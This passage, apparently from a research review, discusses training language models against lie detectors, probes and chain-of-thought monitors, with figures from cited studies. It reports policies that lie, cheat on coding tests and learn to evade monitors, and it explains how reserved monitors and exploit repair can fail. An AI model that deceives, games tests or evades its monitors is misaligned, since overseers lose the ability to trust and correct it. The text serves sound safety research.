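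A weak penalty also made the lies easy to notice for anyone comparing several answers. At β = 0.001, every answer followed the same cautious-sounding template with a few details filled in. At the default of 0.1, answers were much more varied and fluent. The policy that lied 93 percent of the time seems to have had that default penalty too, so a moderate penalty can remove the strange text without removing the lies.

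The formula for the best policy under a penalty helps explain why. An unflagged lie earned one point more than the truth, so at β = 0.1 training should make it about 22,000 (e¹⁰) times more likely relative to the truth. If the reference model gave one unflagged lie for every 80 truthful answers, the best policy would give about 275 lies for every truthful answer. At β = 1, the factor would be only 2.7, and the best policy would give about 29 truthful answers for every lie.

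By the same calculation, lying would still have earned more reward than honesty at 95 percent recall, so the default penalty can't explain why policies became honest there. Cundy and Gleave suggest that the reward model had too few unflagged lies in its training data to learn to recognize them. Consistent with this, when they trained the reward model on the exact scores, the detector needed higher recall to keep the policy honest. The honesty therefore depended partly on the reward model's failure to recognize unflagged lies, which a more capable reward model might learn to do.

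Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) tested this worry in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, using Llama models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and holding the KL divergence near 0.15. When the detector's recall was 99 percent, the share of answers that were undetected lies fell from 34 percent for the smallest model to 14 percent for the largest. They counted undetected lies at one fixed threshold, different from the one used in training.

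Larger reward models learned a stronger preference for unflagged lies when recall was 80 percent or lower, but the larger policies still ended up more honest, apparently because their reference models lied less to begin with. In 12 of 14 groups of experiments, Hollinsworth and colleagues found no significant difference between the effect of the reference model's rate of undetected lying and that of the reward model's preference.

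How much staying close to a reference model limits evasion therefore depends on how honest that model already is. If the limit is 0.15 nats for a whole answer, training could raise the rate of unflagged lies from 1 percent in the reference model to about 10 percent, or from 10 percent to about 30.

At high recall, the detector also flagged more than half of the truthful answers when Hollinsworth and colleagues trained it on text from other models and applied it to answers elicited from the 8-billion-parameter model itself. To avoid this mismatch, a developer would need labelled lies from the model in question, which are hard to collect if the model rarely lies or lies well.

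### Training on some monitors and reserving others

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* proposes training on several different monitors and keeping others for evaluation. If the training monitors are varied enough, behaving well might be easier than evading all of them. The post cites Anthropic's backdoor experiment, in which the model trained against two monitors could no longer use its reasoning to improve its hidden attacks. It also cites Josh Levy's point that if Baker and colleagues had given their monitor access to the agent's actions, solving the task honestly might have been easier than disguising both the reasoning and the code.

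A monitor kept only for checking is useful only if its mistakes differ from those of the monitors used in training. Wong and colleagues trained a model against one language-model judge, whose accuracy then fell by 43 percentage points. The accuracy of three other judges, which the model had never faced, fell by 30 to 34 points. All four judges were language models with the same instructions, so a reserve judge that differs only in who made it gives little protection. A check on files or outcomes should be less likely to fail in the same way.

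Nanda suggests that developers who train against a probe keep it frozen throughout training, then fit a new probe to the finished model for evaluation. He is more worried about refitting the probe every 100 steps or so, which might work better in the short term but would push the model toward internal states that no probe can read. One commenter thought that a model trained by reinforcement learning to evade a single frozen probe might evade others too. Nanda replied that nobody yet knows how easily this happens.

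Reserved monitors also lose value as developers act on their results. Suppose a developer makes ten slightly different versions of a misaligned model, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of passing the reserved test. The chance that at least one passes is 65 percent. The 2026 post quotes a proposal by Beren Millidge to examine a model more strictly the more rounds of adjustment it has been through, and to abandon the whole process if the model fails any reserved check. The proposal is statistically sound, but following it would require a company to throw away expensive work because of one alarm, which may be false.

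A gentler option is to drop flagged answers from training without penalizing them. When Wong and colleagues did this with a probe, the model's internal states did not drift away from what the probe detected. But some models still learned to cheat, using answers that the probe had missed from the start. When the monitor was a judge, dropping answers did not help. Stronger penalties suppressed more cheating but caused more drift. When the penalty was the probe's graded score, weighted at twice the task reward, 40 percent of runs degenerated into giving only incorrect answers.

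### Repairing the task

Developers can also use a monitor to find exploits, then fix the tests so that those exploits stop working. The agent would gain from hiding an exploit if flagged reasoning were penalized, but after the fix, the exploit earns no reward whether or not the agent mentions it.

Baker and colleagues warned, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, that fixing only the exploits a monitor finds could push a model slightly toward exploits the monitor can't find, though they had seen no evidence of this. Suppose an agent has ten exploits, uses each in 3 percent of runs, and always announces eight of them, so the monitor catches only those eight. Repairing them reduces cheating from 30 to 6 percent of runs at first, but it also lowers the monitor's recall from 80 percent to zero. The two unannounced exploits still earn full reward, so further training can make them more common.

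Developers can reduce this selection by looking for exploits in other ways, such as running hidden tests or reading random runs. A second search also helps them estimate how many exploits they have missed. If the monitor finds 40 exploits and a separate audit finds 20, including 16 that the monitor had found, the monitor's recall is probably around 80 percent. There would then be about 50 exploits in total, six of which nobody has found. This assumes the two searches are independent, and the estimated total will be too low if both tend to miss the same subtle exploits.

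Making the tasks easier is another way to change the environment without acting directly on the reasoning. In Wong and colleagues' coding experiments, the model initially solved 20 percent of the hard problems and 49 percent of the easy ones. Without a monitor, every run on the hard set ended in cheating, compared with 60 percent of runs on the easy set, where cheating took hold about 70 steps later on average. This fits the invented coding tasks, but easier problems are only a partial remedy, since most of the easy runs still ended in cheating and developers eventually need to train on hard problems.

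### Stopping early

Mowshowitz describes training against a monitor as a sequence of three stages. At first the model cheats and gets caught. With a little pressure it stops cheating, because that is the easier solution to find. With much more pressure it learns to fool the monitor. Baker and colleagues' penalized agent roughly followed this course, which suggests stopping this training before the last stage.

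When Wong and colleagues penalized answers that a probe flagged, the models first learned to cheat in ways that the probe already missed. Their internal states began to shift away from the probe only after cheating had become the dominant behaviour. Stopping training before that shift might have kept the probe usable, but it would not have produced an honest model.

A developer also needs to know when to stop training, and they can't judge this from a falling number of flags from the monitor used in training. They would have to track cheating with a reserved monitor or a check on outcomes, and keep the version of the model saved just before the measured rate began to rise. Choosing the best of 20 saved versions this way puts only light pressure on the reserved check, but the pressure adds up if the developer repeats the choice for every new model.
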